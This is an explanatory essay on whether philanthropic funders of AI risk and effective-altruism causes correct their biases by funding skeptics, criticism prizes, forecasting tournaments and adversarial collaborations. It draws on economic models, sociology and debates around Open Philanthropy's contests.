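# Funding skeptics and adversarial collaborations as a check on the bias of cause-driven funders

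## Why a funder with a cause might pay its critics

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of work on the risks of artificial intelligence, gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) for its report on a tournament about threats to human survival. Schukraft wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it gave the money because the results were "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

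Other philanthropic funders also spend on a cause because they hold a strong view about it, and set aside a little of the money for people likely to argue against them. The practice responds to an old worry that funders bias research. Research that companies pay for favours the sponsor's commercial interests more often than publicly funded research does. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* analyses this pattern as a failure of knowledge, though scholars debate whether it is an ethical or political problem instead. A cause funder has nothing to sell, but its commitment to the cause gives it an interest in the results. Cause-funder bias is the tilt in what gets studied, published or believed that comes from the funder's prior view. A closely related bias in nutrition science is called "white hat bias", which *The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research* describes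 as the distortion of findings in the service of righteous ends.

A funder with a cause has a reason to want correction that a drug company lacks, because if the cause is mistaken, the funder has wasted its money by its own standards. But it has few ordinary ways of discovering the mistake. Coefficient Giving (2025) observed, when announcing Open Philanthropy's change of name, that a company that makes no profit eventually shuts down. Nothing comparable pushes philanthropic money towards better uses. Mistakes are even harder to detect in AI funding. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that an extinction happens once, so grantmakers must judge their success by indirect indicators, which often rest on the strategic views they already hold.

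### The funders and the forecasters

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). GiveWell caps the support it takes from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures at 20 percent of its operating expenses. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, by which time it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. Campos and Schiff put its AI risk grants at $330 million by 2023. Coefficient Giving may not remain dominant, because the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged 80% of their wealth. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* cites an estimate of $37.8 billion for those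 pledges, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away by the time it was renamed.

GiveWell has run its own contest for criticism of its estimates, in a field where trials and death rates provide some of the feedback that AI risk lacks. *Change Their Minds, Win Money* (Daily Nous, 2022) described the much shorter-lived FTX Future Fund as a philanthropic collective funded mainly by the creator of a cryptocurrency exchange. In September 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's basic assumptions about AI. Before the December deadline, FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably not be paid.

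FRI, a research group, ran the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the subject of the $75,000 award, and a 2023 collaboration between people who disagreed about AI risk. It recruited superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The Future Fund had also lined up a panel of them as judges. Superforecasters appeal to a cause-driven funder because their record is measurable and they are independent of the cause. Nobody can check yet whether their skill at short-range questions carries over to forecasts about the year 2100.

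Forecasters and funders in this field state their views as credences, the probabilities they assign to claims. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, published the credences of the Open Philanthropy staff who would judge the entries. The judges' credences that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. AGI here means, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%, a tenfold spread within one organisation. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The second range is conditional, so a judge at 50% could still think AGI by 2070 unlikely.

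### How a conviction tilts research

A funder can bias a field by choosing whom to fund, even if it never dictates results. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Around 1980 cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. A Harvard group around Bernard Lown counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and another researcher in the field, Winkle, measured whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, but cancelled Winkle's contracts when he began to find deadly side effects. Morganroth's views did not change after he was funded. But researchers with industry money published more, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels, and their measure became the default even among colleagues who took nothing from industry. In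 1989 a randomised trial showed that the drugs raised the risk of death. Estimates of how many people they killed start in the tens of thousands.

Holman and Bruner built a simulation to test whether this outcome can arise when all the researchers are honest. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments with true success rates of 50% and 45%. Each runs trials of whichever treatment looks better, shares the data with colleagues and updates by Bayes's rule. Each researcher's method has its own bias, a random shift in how successful a treatment appears. Occasionally someone leaves, and the newcomer copies the method of researcher *k* with probability *E*ₖ / Σ*E*ₙ, which is *k*'s share of all the trials run. A company then pays for extra trials by anyone whose method favours the worse treatment by more than a set margin. Small amounts of this money significantly lower the chance that the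 group settles on the better treatment, even though the money changes nobody's judgement. The effect disappears if everyone starts with the same method, because the company then has nobody to pick out.

That mechanism does not depend on the profit motive. A foundation acting in good faith would produce the same drift if it favoured people whose methods made its cause look urgent. We cannot learn from a simulation about drug companies how far AI funders select in this way, but their reach is clear. Campos and Schiff describe Open Philanthropy's money flowing into fellowships, conferences, academic labs and independent researchers, and spreading its "strategic preferences and ideology". The numbers are firmer in global health. BMJ Group reports that more than half of the $5.5 billion the Gates Foundation gave the World Health Organization between 2000 and 2024 went to vaccines and polio, while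 relatively little went to other matters that the WHO itself considered important.

Applicants also guess at what a funder wants. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who blames the fashion for mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out what goes on inside a neural network) on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Two academics in a neighbouring field make a similar point: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." These are opinions from people with other research priorities, not measurements of the effect. But Open Philanthropy took the pressure seriously enough to keep its contest judges anonymous, so that entrants would not write for any one person's beliefs, though it also told them that its published work broadly represented the panel's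 views.

A third route is uneven scrutiny. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, gives an example from inside the community of forecasters. One way to estimate AI risk is to split it into steps and multiply the probabilities, as Joe Carlsmith, whose work Open Philanthropy counts among its own, has done. This tends to give lower estimates than other methods. That could mean the method is biased downwards, or that several separate things really do have to go wrong. Sempere felt social pressure to blame the method for the low estimates and drop the second explanation, when the principled course was to give both explanations some weight.

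Some critics also keep their doubts to themselves. *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA* (Gooen, 2023) discusses effective altruism (EA), the movement for evidence-based giving to which most of these funders have ties. Gooen writes that EA has few funders and their opinions seem highly correlated, so upsetting one can feel like a lifetime ban from senior positions. Gooen finds the funders intimidating despite having done funding work and knowing many of them personally. A commenter on the essay reported speaking to many people who doubt the movement's focus on the far future but conclude, rationally in the commenter's view, that it is not smart to say so. *Lessons Learned From Successful Papanicolaou Cytology Cervical Cancer Prevention* recounts a similar complaint about malaria research. In 2008, the head of the WHO's malaria programme warned that Gates Foundation money had locked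 leading scientists into a "cartel", each with an interest in protecting the others' work.

Not everyone agrees with this account. The blogger behind Ineffective Altruism replied to Gooen that effective altruists read the criticism closely, send speaking invitations and are more tolerant than many other communities the blogger belongs to. *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles* attributes most fears of losing funding among good-faith critics to imposter syndrome. All of this evidence is anecdotal, and it is skewed because the people who decided to keep quiet are the hardest to count.

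Fear may matter less than lack of interest. Sempere quotes a fellow forecaster who compares the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders far outnumber full-time opponents. Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million will usually work on something else. People who take the risk seriously spend years refining their case, and they can easily rebut the skeptics' arguments, which remain first reactions.

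### Five ways to pay for disagreement

Funders have five remedies in use, and they differ most in what the funder has to give up.

A commissioned outside review demands the least of a funder. The funder hires someone to examine a programme or an argument, provides what the reviewer needs, and has to accept whatever the reviewer finds. It still chooses the reviewer and the question. Klemin, the editor of Open Philanthropy's newsletter, mentions a mild example, a commissioned case study of corporate campaigns for farm animal welfare. The foundation then wrote about the findings.

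A criticism prize is money offered publicly for the best arguments against the sponsor's views or work. The sponsor has to state its beliefs precisely enough for strangers to attack them, and then has to read the entries. Competition can distort what people submit. An entrant in another prize, commenting on *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022), had noticed an incentive to hide information so that the entry would seem more novel. Prizes also advertise the sponsor's questions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) lists prize competitions and forecasting among four mechanisms by which the field develops and passes on its ideas, so a criticism prize can also recruit people into the field.

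In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities on precisely worded questions, often exchange reasons and revise their forecasts, and are scored on the questions that are eventually resolved. The funder must accept questions precise enough to score and a group of forecasters that may include people who think its cause is overrated.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree decide in advance what evidence would count, then examine it together. This requires more candour than a prize does, because the funder's side must say beforehand which findings would count against it. Much of the work is looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers should change someone's view on the main dispute. In a comment under the contest announcement in March 2023, Schukraft described one such project on AI risk and hoped it would produce "a consensus of cruxes".

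The last remedy is a standing grant to a skeptic, paid before the criticism exists and continued after the funder hears it. It is the only one of the five that directly addresses Sempere's problem, because it pays for the years of work that a skeptical case needs. Clear examples are scarce. Open Philanthropy did not fund the XPT specifically, but in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million over three years for FRI's later research. However, FRI studies forecasting and is not a declared opponent. Transformer, whose article criticises the field's dependence on a small circle of donors, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

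When Holman and Bruner added a second, independent funder to their simulation, one that rewarded the most productive researchers, the bias got worse. Industry money had already made the researchers it favoured more productive, so they received the second funder's money too. A foundation that chose skeptics by publication record, in a field its own grants had built, would likewise favour researchers it had already funded.

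### What might change

When a funder does one of these things, four results are possible, and people who discuss such exercises often confuse them.

The participants' beliefs may change, and comparing their credences before and after can show this. The funder's may change too, but that is harder to see. A reader of the forum version of *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* asked how much the organisation had changed its views, and Schukraft answered that it was a mistake to think of it as having a single view. When staff credences range from 5% to 50%, an essay could change one judge's credence a lot without changing the views of the institution as a whole.

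Criticism may change a funder's spending, but a funder can also change its beliefs without changing what it spends. For example, a foundation willing to support AI safety at any probability of doom above 2% has no reason to change its grants when critics persuade it to lower its estimate from 20% to 10%. Sempere, who put the chance of doom at around 10%, did not think the difference between his estimate and much higher ones mattered greatly in practice, except that it made bunkers and other general protections somewhat more attractive.

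Finally, paying critics may change outsiders' opinion of the funder. In the comments on the contest announcement, David Thorstad argued for judges from outside Open Philanthropy, partly because they would give the contest "broader credibility". Another commenter replied that the purpose was to inform Open Philanthropy, not to gain prestige. A funder can gain credibility without changing its beliefs or budgets. Gooen sees a "massive difference" between a group that says it is open to criticism and one that people feel comfortable criticising.

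People's views of paying critics depend on what they expect it to achieve. Defenders say it corrects the funder's beliefs and spending by bringing in arguments that nobody would otherwise have made. Detractors say it mainly gives the funder legitimacy, because a funder that picks the critics and the judges can look open to correction at little risk to its plans. Others say it benefits onlookers, who get a clear account of the dispute from opponents who still disagree about as much as they did at the start.

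## The case that paid criticism corrects a funder's errors

Good criticism of a cause is scarce partly because the critic does the work and other people get the benefit. An essay that exposed a mistake in a foundation's main programme could be worth millions of dollars in better grants, but the essayist would receive none of it. Lizka, finm and jtm (2022), in *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming*, planned prizes for criticism of effective altruism because they expected good criticism to be "undersupplied relative to its real value". One commenter, John Halstead, wanted to go further and pay philosophers outside the movement to criticise its core essays. Schukraft and Favaloro announced another contest, and in a reply to comments Schukraft hoped it would be "one small push against groupthink" at Open Philanthropy.

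The fullest argument for bringing in opponents comes from behavioural science, where Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock lead the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania. With two co-authors, they argue in *Keep your enemies close* (Clark, Costello and colleagues, 2022) that researchers have great freedom in how they measure a concept, and can pick a definition that protects their theory from rejection. Open data and published plans do not prevent this, because a researcher can be open about a test that was never likely to count against the theory. Rival camps then publish for decades without addressing each other's arguments. Clark and Tetlock propose that opponents design the test together.

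Clark, Isch and colleagues (2024), in *Assume a can opener*, explain why like-minded teams rarely do this for themselves. Researchers often know of other measures and settings that bear on their theory, but either avoid them or leave the results unpublished. They want their findings to look important and widely applicable, so they have little motive to list all the conditions under which the theory might fail. An opponent has that motive, and will also reject tests that look fatally flawed, which keeps the joint list short enough to be practical.

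There is some evidence that adversarial collaboration works. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 people in 13 such projects. Most rated the quality of the work above that of their other research, and nobody rated it lower. The three who had served as neutral arbiters could see that the teams, left alone, would have made different choices and reached confident, contradictory results. But these people were judging their own papers. All their projects had reached publication or come close, and nobody from an abandoned collaboration replied.

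A foundation's staff can be in much the same position as a like-minded research team. They choose which questions to commission, and they may know which answers would make the programme look bad.

### Why two advocates can beat one neutral expert

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985; journal version 1986), Milgrom and Roberts analyze when a decision maker can rely on people who want a particular decision. They assume that these parties already have the facts and can hide them but not falsify them. A sophisticated decision maker knows what each party wants and what it could have disclosed, so they treat silence as a bad sign and may not need a second party at all. An unsophisticated decision maker learns only what somebody reports, and is more likely to hear an awkward fact if the parties want different things.

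Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full disclosure is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known. Adding parties doesn't help if they would all hide the same facts. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision maker, but can make up for a lack of knowledge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Ravindran and Cui's *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) reaches a similar result for parties who choose which experiments to run. If only two truths are possible and the parties' interests are exactly opposed, the truth always comes out in equilibrium unless none of the parties cares about the answer. This gives a funder a reason to pay a real opponent instead of another sympathetic reviewer.

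Somebody also has to find the facts, and Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask how to pay for that. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, set out the model. A decision maker can keep the status quo or move away from it in either of two directions. Evidence may exist for either move, and looking for it takes effort that nobody can check. Contracts can reward people only for the decision, because outsiders can verify the decision but not the evidence. Evidence on only one side justifies a move, while evidence on both sides cancels out and leaves the status quo in place.

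This cancelling weakens a single investigator's incentive to search both sides. Someone who has found a strong argument for changing a decision gains nothing from finding an equally strong argument against the change, because the two together have the same effect as finding nothing. Suppose that searching either side costs $1,000 of effort and has a 40% chance of success. An investigator who earns a bonus whenever the decision changes has a 40% chance of earning it after searching one side, and a 48% chance (2 × 0.4 × 0.6) of finding exactly one argument and earning it after searching both. The second search adds only eight percentage points, so the bonus must reach $12,500 to make that search worthwhile, and the funder then pays an expected $6,000.

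The decision maker could instead hire two advocates, each of whom earns a bonus only if the decision goes their way. An advocate who searches has a 24% chance (0.4 × 0.6) of earning the bonus, and one who doesn't search has none. A bonus of about $4,170 is enough to make searching worthwhile, and the decision maker can expect to pay the two advocates $2,000 in total. If each search had at least a 50% chance of success, no bonus would persuade the single investigator to search both sides.

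In the model, nobody can forge or hide evidence, and people search only for the money. Many researchers are conscientious and would examine both sides without such a bonus. Still, *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, reports that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents even when contracts can also reward the information itself.

If two advocates search at the same time and one finds evidence early, the other can at best restore the status quo, which earns no reward, so the other stops looking. Beniers and colleagues show that the decision maker can avoid this cheaply by having the advocates search in turn and setting the second one's reward after seeing what the first found. A foundation that publishes its case and then pays critics to answer it is doing roughly this. The drawback is a slower decision or a less complete search.

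Competition can also backfire. In a model of political advisers, Dur found that it made them less willing to produce information.

### What the missing findings are worth

Suppose ten independent findings bear on whether a cause deserves its funding, five for and five against, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. A favourable finding is then twice as likely to turn up if the cause deserves the money as if it does not, and the reverse holds for an unfavourable one. A reader applying Bayes's rule takes the starting odds, doubles them for each favourable finding and halves them for each unfavourable one.

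A reader who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1. The funder publicises the five favourable findings, and the reader takes them at face value. Each one doubles the odds, which rise to 32 to 1, or 97%, although nobody has told the reader anything false. The funder then pays an opponent to report the other five. Each of these halves the odds, so the reader returns to 50%. Even if the opponent found only three of the five, the reader would come down to 4 to 1, or 80%. A reader who heard only from the opponent would be at 3%, so the opponent alone is no better a guide than the funder alone.

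Milgrom and Roberts's sophisticated decision maker would have stayed at 50% even without an opponent. Anyone who knew that ten findings existed, and that the funder would publicise all the helpful ones, could infer that the five it left out were unfavourable. But outsiders seldom know how many findings exist.

Paying a critic can cost little compared with the grants at stake. Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in its contest. To illustrate with invented odds, suppose the contest had a 5% chance of raising the value of $100 million in yearly grants by 5%. The expected gain would be 0.05 × 0.05 × $100 million, or $250,000, in the first year, which is more than the prize money. If the improvement lasted three years, the expected gain would be $750,000.

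But the one-year margin is small. If the chance of improvement is 1%, the expected gain falls to $50,000. Staff time spent reading entries adds to the cost, and persuasive but mistaken criticism could make the grants worse. Even a 1% chance of a 5% loss would reduce the original expected gain by $50,000, to less than the cost of the prize. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the funder can recognise good criticism and how likely it is to act on it.

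### Agreeing on the test first

The ten findings had fixed weights, but people tend to reconsider the weight of a finding once they know which way it points. Because no study is flawless, a reader committed to the cause can find a fault in each unfavourable finding, treat it as worthless and stay at 97%. Agreeing on the test beforehand makes this harder, because each side has to say how much a result would count before it knows which side the result will favour.

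*In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off* (Berger, 2022) reports that both sides of an adversarial collaboration must name a study that could come out either way, and agree to "at least slightly modify" their views if it goes against them. Clark calls these terms "conditions of falsifiability". One of Clark's projects brought together researchers who think people judge new information fairly well and researchers who think people bend it to fit what they want to believe. In the first study, people were just as sensitive to the quality of information when they disliked its message, but they also rated unwelcome information as lower in quality, so each side had to concede something.

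A commitment of this kind has to cover both favorable and unfavorable results. Before a study, a person's credence should equal the average of the credences they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. Someone at 20% who thinks two results are equally likely, and would move to 30% after one, must be prepared to drop to 10% after the other. Writing both numbers down in advance exposes anyone who meant to count the welcome result as support and dismiss the unwelcome one as noise.

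It also matters who designed the study. Schwitzgebel, in *Adversarial Collaboration* (2021), points out that an adversary who took part cannot as easily complain that the experiment was done wrong. One of the researchers who answered Isch and colleagues made a similar point: "We had to all agree up front what a good project looked like". The usual alternative, this person said, was to argue afterwards about data that only one side had collected. Mayo, in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*, connects adversarial collaboration with her idea of a severe test, roughly one that a claim would probably fail if it were false.

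In an exchange with Clark and Ferguson, published as *Adversarial Collaborations*, the psychologist Lee Jussim recommends combining such collaborations with a registered report, in which a journal accepts a study based on its plan, before the researchers collect data. Jussim and a colleague used a registered report to repeat a famous 2012 study of sexist bias in science, working with two researchers who were more inclined to believe it. Their three larger studies found the opposite of the original result, with faculty biased against male applicants. Jussim still doubted that this would change the minds of many people who believed the original. A collaboration agreement binds only the people who make it, so the funder has to be one of them.

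### If the funder does not update

A funder that ignores its critics stays at 97% in the first example and gets nothing for its $225,000 in the second. This is a serious possibility. Kahneman, who named the method, said in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* that "People don't change their minds". Among the participants Isch and colleagues surveyed, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave a more complicated answer. None said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their adversary's views had not changed enough.

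Defenders reply that criticism can correct errors without making anyone abandon their position. An arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not warranted it because both sides had probably been exaggerating. Smaller corrections did occur, as when one participant found that a choice in their own team's analysis partly explained its disagreement with the existing model. A funder could benefit from corrections of that size, since the prize in the illustration needed to raise the value of the grants by only 5% to be worthwhile.

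Incentives might also help. *Proof of principle for a self-governing prediction and forecasting reward algorithm* (Gonzalez-Hernandez, Marino and colleagues, 2023) simulated experts who earned more for accurate forecasts, for questions on which their forecasts differed, and for agreeing afterwards about what had happened. The group moved towards the truth as long as the experts cared enough about the rewards and their bias stayed below a threshold. A foundation would have to create its own incentive, for example by publishing its credences and what would change them.

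Berger reports a more specific doubt from Tetlock, who was less sure the method would work where policy stakes are high, because one side may fear a missed danger more than a false alarm and keep changing what evidence it would accept. A funder worried about human extinction fits that description. A defender can answer that this fear should influence the funder's spending but not its probability estimate. That protects the accuracy of the funder's beliefs, but correcting them may still not change its spending, as with the foundation that would support AI safety at any probability of doom above 2%.

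### If critics write for the judges

Entrants who want a prize have a reason to write what the judges will like. Thorstad, who wanted outside judges for Open Philanthropy's contest, distinguished arguments that the foundation finds compelling from arguments that are compelling. Defenders reply that a funder can pay for changed beliefs instead of agreeable essays, as Open Philanthropy did when it gave two-thirds of the weight in judging to whether an entry changed a judge's beliefs. Flattery should score badly under that rule, but so might a sound argument that is unfamiliar to the judges. Schukraft acknowledged that they might miss an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview.

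Commenters on the contest for critiques of effective altruism worried that it could create the opposite bias. If only criticism can win, someone who starts with a doubt and finds it was mistaken has a reason to hide that. One of the organisers replied that the contest should reward "the process, not the conclusion", and that an investigation that ended less negative than it began should count.

In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, advocates are useful because they look for evidence on one side, which is a reason to worry less about one-sided critics. But the reader has to know that the critic was hired to make a case, and the evidence has to be hard to fake. Much criticism of AI risk consists of arguments about events that have not happened, which a judge cannot check the way one checks a trial result. The model therefore supports paying for checkable findings more strongly than paying for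 essays.

An adversarial collaboration avoids the problem of pleasing judges, because the participants can agree to publish whichever side the results favour. But it depends on opponents agreeing to take part. In the exchange with Jussim, Ferguson said such projects work best among people who like each other and do not mind being wrong. He thought it a fantasy that scholars who had tried to destroy each other would give up years to work together. Jussim accepted that this was mostly true but called it a practical difficulty, and Clark wants funders and journals to reward people who take part. Funding can pay for the years of work, but a funder's harshest critics may still refuse to work with its allies.

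## The case that paid criticism mainly buys legitimacy

Donors, recruits and journalists may trust a foundation more if it pays people to criticise its work, and few of them will check what it did with the criticism. A criticism prize would then be a legitimacy signal, meaning that its main effect is to make the foundation look open to correction.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the general theory in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), drawing on examples such as schools, hospitals and firms but not running a test of their own. They argue that organisations adopt procedures that outsiders consider rational and proper because this brings legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the procedures improve the work. If a procedure would disrupt the work, the organisation keeps it for show and carries on as before, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.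 One of their examples is a firm's econometric analyses. Even if nobody reads or believes them, they reassure investors and help managers show that they decided prudently if a plan fails.

This can happen without hypocrisy, because people inside such an organisation usually assume in good faith that their colleagues are using the procedure as intended. Decoupling is easiest where results are hard to measure, because outsiders then have to judge the organisation by its procedures. If the theory applies here, criticism prizes are more likely to be for show at a funder of AI risk work than at GiveWell, whose results are easier to check.

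### What the contest's organisers asked for

The contest that Lizka and colleagues had pre-announced opened in June 2022, with at least $100,000 in prizes for criticism of effective altruism. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the announcement almost line by line. He welcomed the contest, provided nobody used it to claim that the movement had dealt with its deepest critics.

He mainly objected that the organisers took the movement's basic assumptions for granted. He listed 21 of them, including utilitarian ethics, a preference for what can be measured, and distributing money through grants to organisations. He strongly disagreed with 13. He thought effective altruists wanted criticism of their tactics and, for the most part, their strategy, but only from people who accepted these assumptions.

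The organisers said they wanted to reward entries that changed the judges' minds about something important. Mowshowitz liked that test and asked why they needed any other. The judges would also look for other qualities, and the one that bothered him most was constructiveness, which meant recommending a specific and realistic change where possible. He considered this a common way to prevent criticism, because it discourages people who have found a problem but cannot solve it. It also suits someone who wants to adjust a programme better than someone who thinks the whole approach has failed.

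The organisers kept their promise to accept investigations that ended up agreeing with their target, but Mowshowitz thought entrants would take this to mean that reassurance was welcome. He had similar doubts about the suggested formats, such as checking facts, evaluating organisations and restating outside criticism in terms that effective altruists would accept. He thought none suited someone who rejected a central premise and wanted to say so in their own words. He pointed out that even an adversarial collaboration would devote half its effort to defending its target.

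Much of this argument rests on how the announcement made one reader, Mowshowitz, feel. He conceded that a literal reading often did not support him, and he did not think the organisers had deliberately discouraged deep criticism. One commenter complained that Mowshowitz had rejected the movement's principles without explaining why, so nobody could learn from him. He replied that explaining every disagreement would have taken over the post. Critics who reject many premises at once will often have this problem, and the organisers preferred narrowly focused entries.

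Judges can also unintentionally penalise critics whose views are far from their own. Chris Leong, commenting on the pre-announcement by Lizka and colleagues, observed that the more strongly someone disagrees with a position, the more their criticism looks like bad faith. Every essay has flaws, and they seem much more serious to a reader who thinks its conclusion is disastrous than to one who thinks the essay is vitally important.

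### Which criticism is easy to accept

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks effective altruists are almost too fond of sweeping criticism. In *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, he notes that a careful post by a community leader typically earned 25 to 50 votes on the movement's forum, while a post attacking development aid that relies on randomised trials earned 389.

Alexander compares this with his own profession, psychiatry. The American Psychiatric Association's 2019 meeting held many sessions on racism and bias in the field, and he expects that almost any psychiatrist there would have agreed that psychiatry was systemically racist. The same psychiatrists, he says, get offended if someone asks why they prescribe esketamine for treatment-resistant depression instead of ordinary ketamine. The charge of racism is aimed at nobody in particular and requires little beyond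 more awareness, while the question about ketamine implies that the individual doctor has been failing patients and ought to learn about an unfamiliar drug.

Alexander's example from effective altruism is *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet on Criminal Justice Reform*, also by Sempere. Sempere argued that the programme did much less good than the foundation's others, and that Open Philanthropy had kept it going after this became easy to notice. People answered politely, but they argued about the mathematics and whether the review was too hostile to identifiable staff. Alexander could name people who stood to lose status from the review, but he could think of nobody who would lose status from an essay accusing the movement of being too individualist.

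Alexander and Mowshowitz disagree about which kind of criticism is safe for a funder. In a follow-up on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Alexander said he wrote his essay because he expected someone to argue the opposite, that organisations accept specific criticism to fend off the fundamental kind. Both offer only personal observation, and votes on a forum are evidence about its readers, not about funders.

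They may both be partly right, because either kind of criticism is easy to accept if nobody has to stop doing anything. Nobody has to stop anything after a small correction to a spreadsheet or a denunciation of Western individualism. Accepting Sempere's review in time, however, would have meant closing a programme. How much a funder must change to act on a criticism is therefore a better guide to its openness than how sweeping the criticism is.

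The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen describes another way to accept criticism without much discomfort, which he calls "EA judo". Effective altruists aim to use evidence and reason to do the most good. A critic who says that malaria nets are the wrong priority, or that effective altruists neglect economic growth, is making a claim about what does the most good, and so has joined their project. Effective altruists can thank the critic and ask for evidence and a better alternative. Nielsen says they can respond this way to at least half of the outside criticism he has heard.

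Nielsen counts this among the movement's most attractive features because it allows beliefs to improve, but he complains that it is overused. Critics who say the movement's institutions are prone to fashion, power games and bias get the same answer, that the movement will improve if they show it how. But he thinks that if such faults keep returning, something is probably wrong with the principles too.

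Defenders of paid criticism can accept most of this, since absorbing a valid objection and improving is what they mean by correction. Nielsen's argument supports the opposing case only if the improvement never comes. One of the contest's judges, who read 170 entries, found that most made familiar points, some dating back to 2011. Perhaps effective altruists had agreed with these points for a decade without acting on them. The judge also allowed that critics may not read earlier criticism, or that there may be only a few basic objections to make.

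### The reception of *Democratising Risk*

All these arguments concern criticism that somebody asked for, but no funder had requested *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). It argued that existing methods for studying existential risk were not fit for purpose and might even increase harm. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer explained that she and Kemp had hoped to make room for other approaches in a field that effective altruists funded and largely staffed.

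Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen as likely skeptics, and the published version was the 28th. Many reviewers argued with it respectfully and improved it. But others, often senior scholars, warned in private that researchers who criticised central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said that she and Luke Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. According to her, some of these reviewers tried to prevent publication, and she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

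Grantmakers soon replied that it was not. One promised that the paper would not count against the authors or their institutions. Another wrote that whoever had given the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, offered to help fund in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas and asked people to write to him. A commenter who was about to join Open Philanthropy argued that the fear made little sense. The foundation had repeatedly funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where one of the authors worked, and the commenter could not imagine it stopping because of one paper. The commenter also found no sign that the foundation had funded Kemp's centre at Cambridge since 2015, which would mean it had no funding there to cut.

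Cremer agreed that she had seen no convincing evidence that Open Philanthropy would retaliate, and said her own experience of its staff suggested the opposite. But people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding had believed it would and acted on that belief, which worried her. A funder can hold a contest sincerely and still have this problem, because its reassurances come after a critic has published, too late for those who have already dropped their papers under pressure. Open Philanthropy has also said that most guesses about why it turned down a grant are wrong, which may well be true, but a rejected critic who gets no explanation can only guess.

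Some readers thought the paper deserved its poor reception. The commenter Rubi wrote that it tried to cover too much and asserted things instead of arguing for them. As the main example, Rubi said the paper skipped the obvious counterarguments when discussing differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer answered that the paper was meant to raise open questions, not settle them, and that nobody held more orthodox work to such a high standard.

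Rubi also thought that funders should eventually stop funding people who consistently argue badly, though not because of this paper. Another commenter replied that it is hard to judge someone's research separately from whether you agree with its conclusions. Any criticism prize has the same problem. When a funder's judges reject a hostile entry, outsiders can rarely tell whether the judges were protecting the funder or the essay was weak.

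### Dissent by invitation

Even if critics feel safe, hearing them may not make the funder's staff think harder. Two experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that it matters whether somebody asked for the dissent. Nemeth describes the first in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four sat behind partitions and used computers to discuss how much money an injured person should receive. Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. The messages they saw from the others were scripted. Some participants saw only agreement. Others saw one person argue for a large award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate, with identical arguments in both cases.

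Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending the position they already held.

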